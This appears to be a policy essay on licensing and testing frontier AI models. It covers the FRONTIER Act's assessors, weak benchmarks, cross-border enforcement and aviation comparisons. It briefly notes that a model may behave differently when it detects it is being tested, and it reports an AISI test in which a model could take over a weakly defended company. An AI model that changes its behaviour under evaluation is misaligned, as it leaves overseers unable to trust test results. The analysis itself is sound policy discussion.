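A drug trial counts patients who recover, an aircraft test shows whether a wing bends or breaks, and a reactor study uses the failure rates of real pumps and valves. All three comparisons with frontier models fail because developers have no agreed test for whether a model is safe enough to release, and no list of parts whose failure rates they could combine.

The FRONTIER Act would have each assessor propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, and the government would decide whether they were adequate. An assessor could lose its licence if a change in technology made its methods obsolete. This is a sensible way to encourage better tests, but two assessors could follow their approved plans and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model. An official who had to choose between them would have little basis for the decision beyond the assessors'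 reputations.

Existing tests have other weaknesses. Some, such as two of OpenAI's biology tests, may have become too easy. Unlike a pill, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Test results can also go out of date within weeks, because developers update models and customers give them new tools.

Testing is still useful. AISI's test on a simulated network showed that a model could take over a weakly defended company, which is enough to justify stronger security. Regulators therefore have better grounds for requiring precautions against a demonstrated ability than for certifying that a model is safe. If a licence required proof of safety, regulators would either have to refuse every frontier model or, more likely, would license models whose safety nobody had established.

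### Developers in other countries

A government can make foreign companies obey its rules as a condition of doing business in its market. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and the FRONTIER Act's definitions include foreign commerce. This works for companies that want European or American customers.

Rules enforced through access to a market don't work on a developer that is willing to give up that market. If a foreign company trains a dangerous model, ignores the rules and posts the weights online, a regulator can fine it but may find no assets to seize. The regulator can also forbid local companies to use the model, but an attacker won't obey and may be in a third country. New York's law has even less reach, because it covers only models developed or operated in that state.

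Aviation regulation handles this problem better. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries agree on common safety standards, and the FAA can block new services to the United States by airlines from countries with poor safety oversight. The FAA can do this because foreign airlines must land at American airports to carry passengers there. An AI model, however, can do harm in a country without anyone there having approved its entry.

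An international agreement could close some of this gap if its members could check one another's compliance. They would have to decide what to inspect, such as data centres, training runs or test results. Test results would be the hardest to agree on because suitable tests are lacking. Until such an agreement exists, restrictions in one country mainly give it time to repair its own systems before open-weight models catch up.
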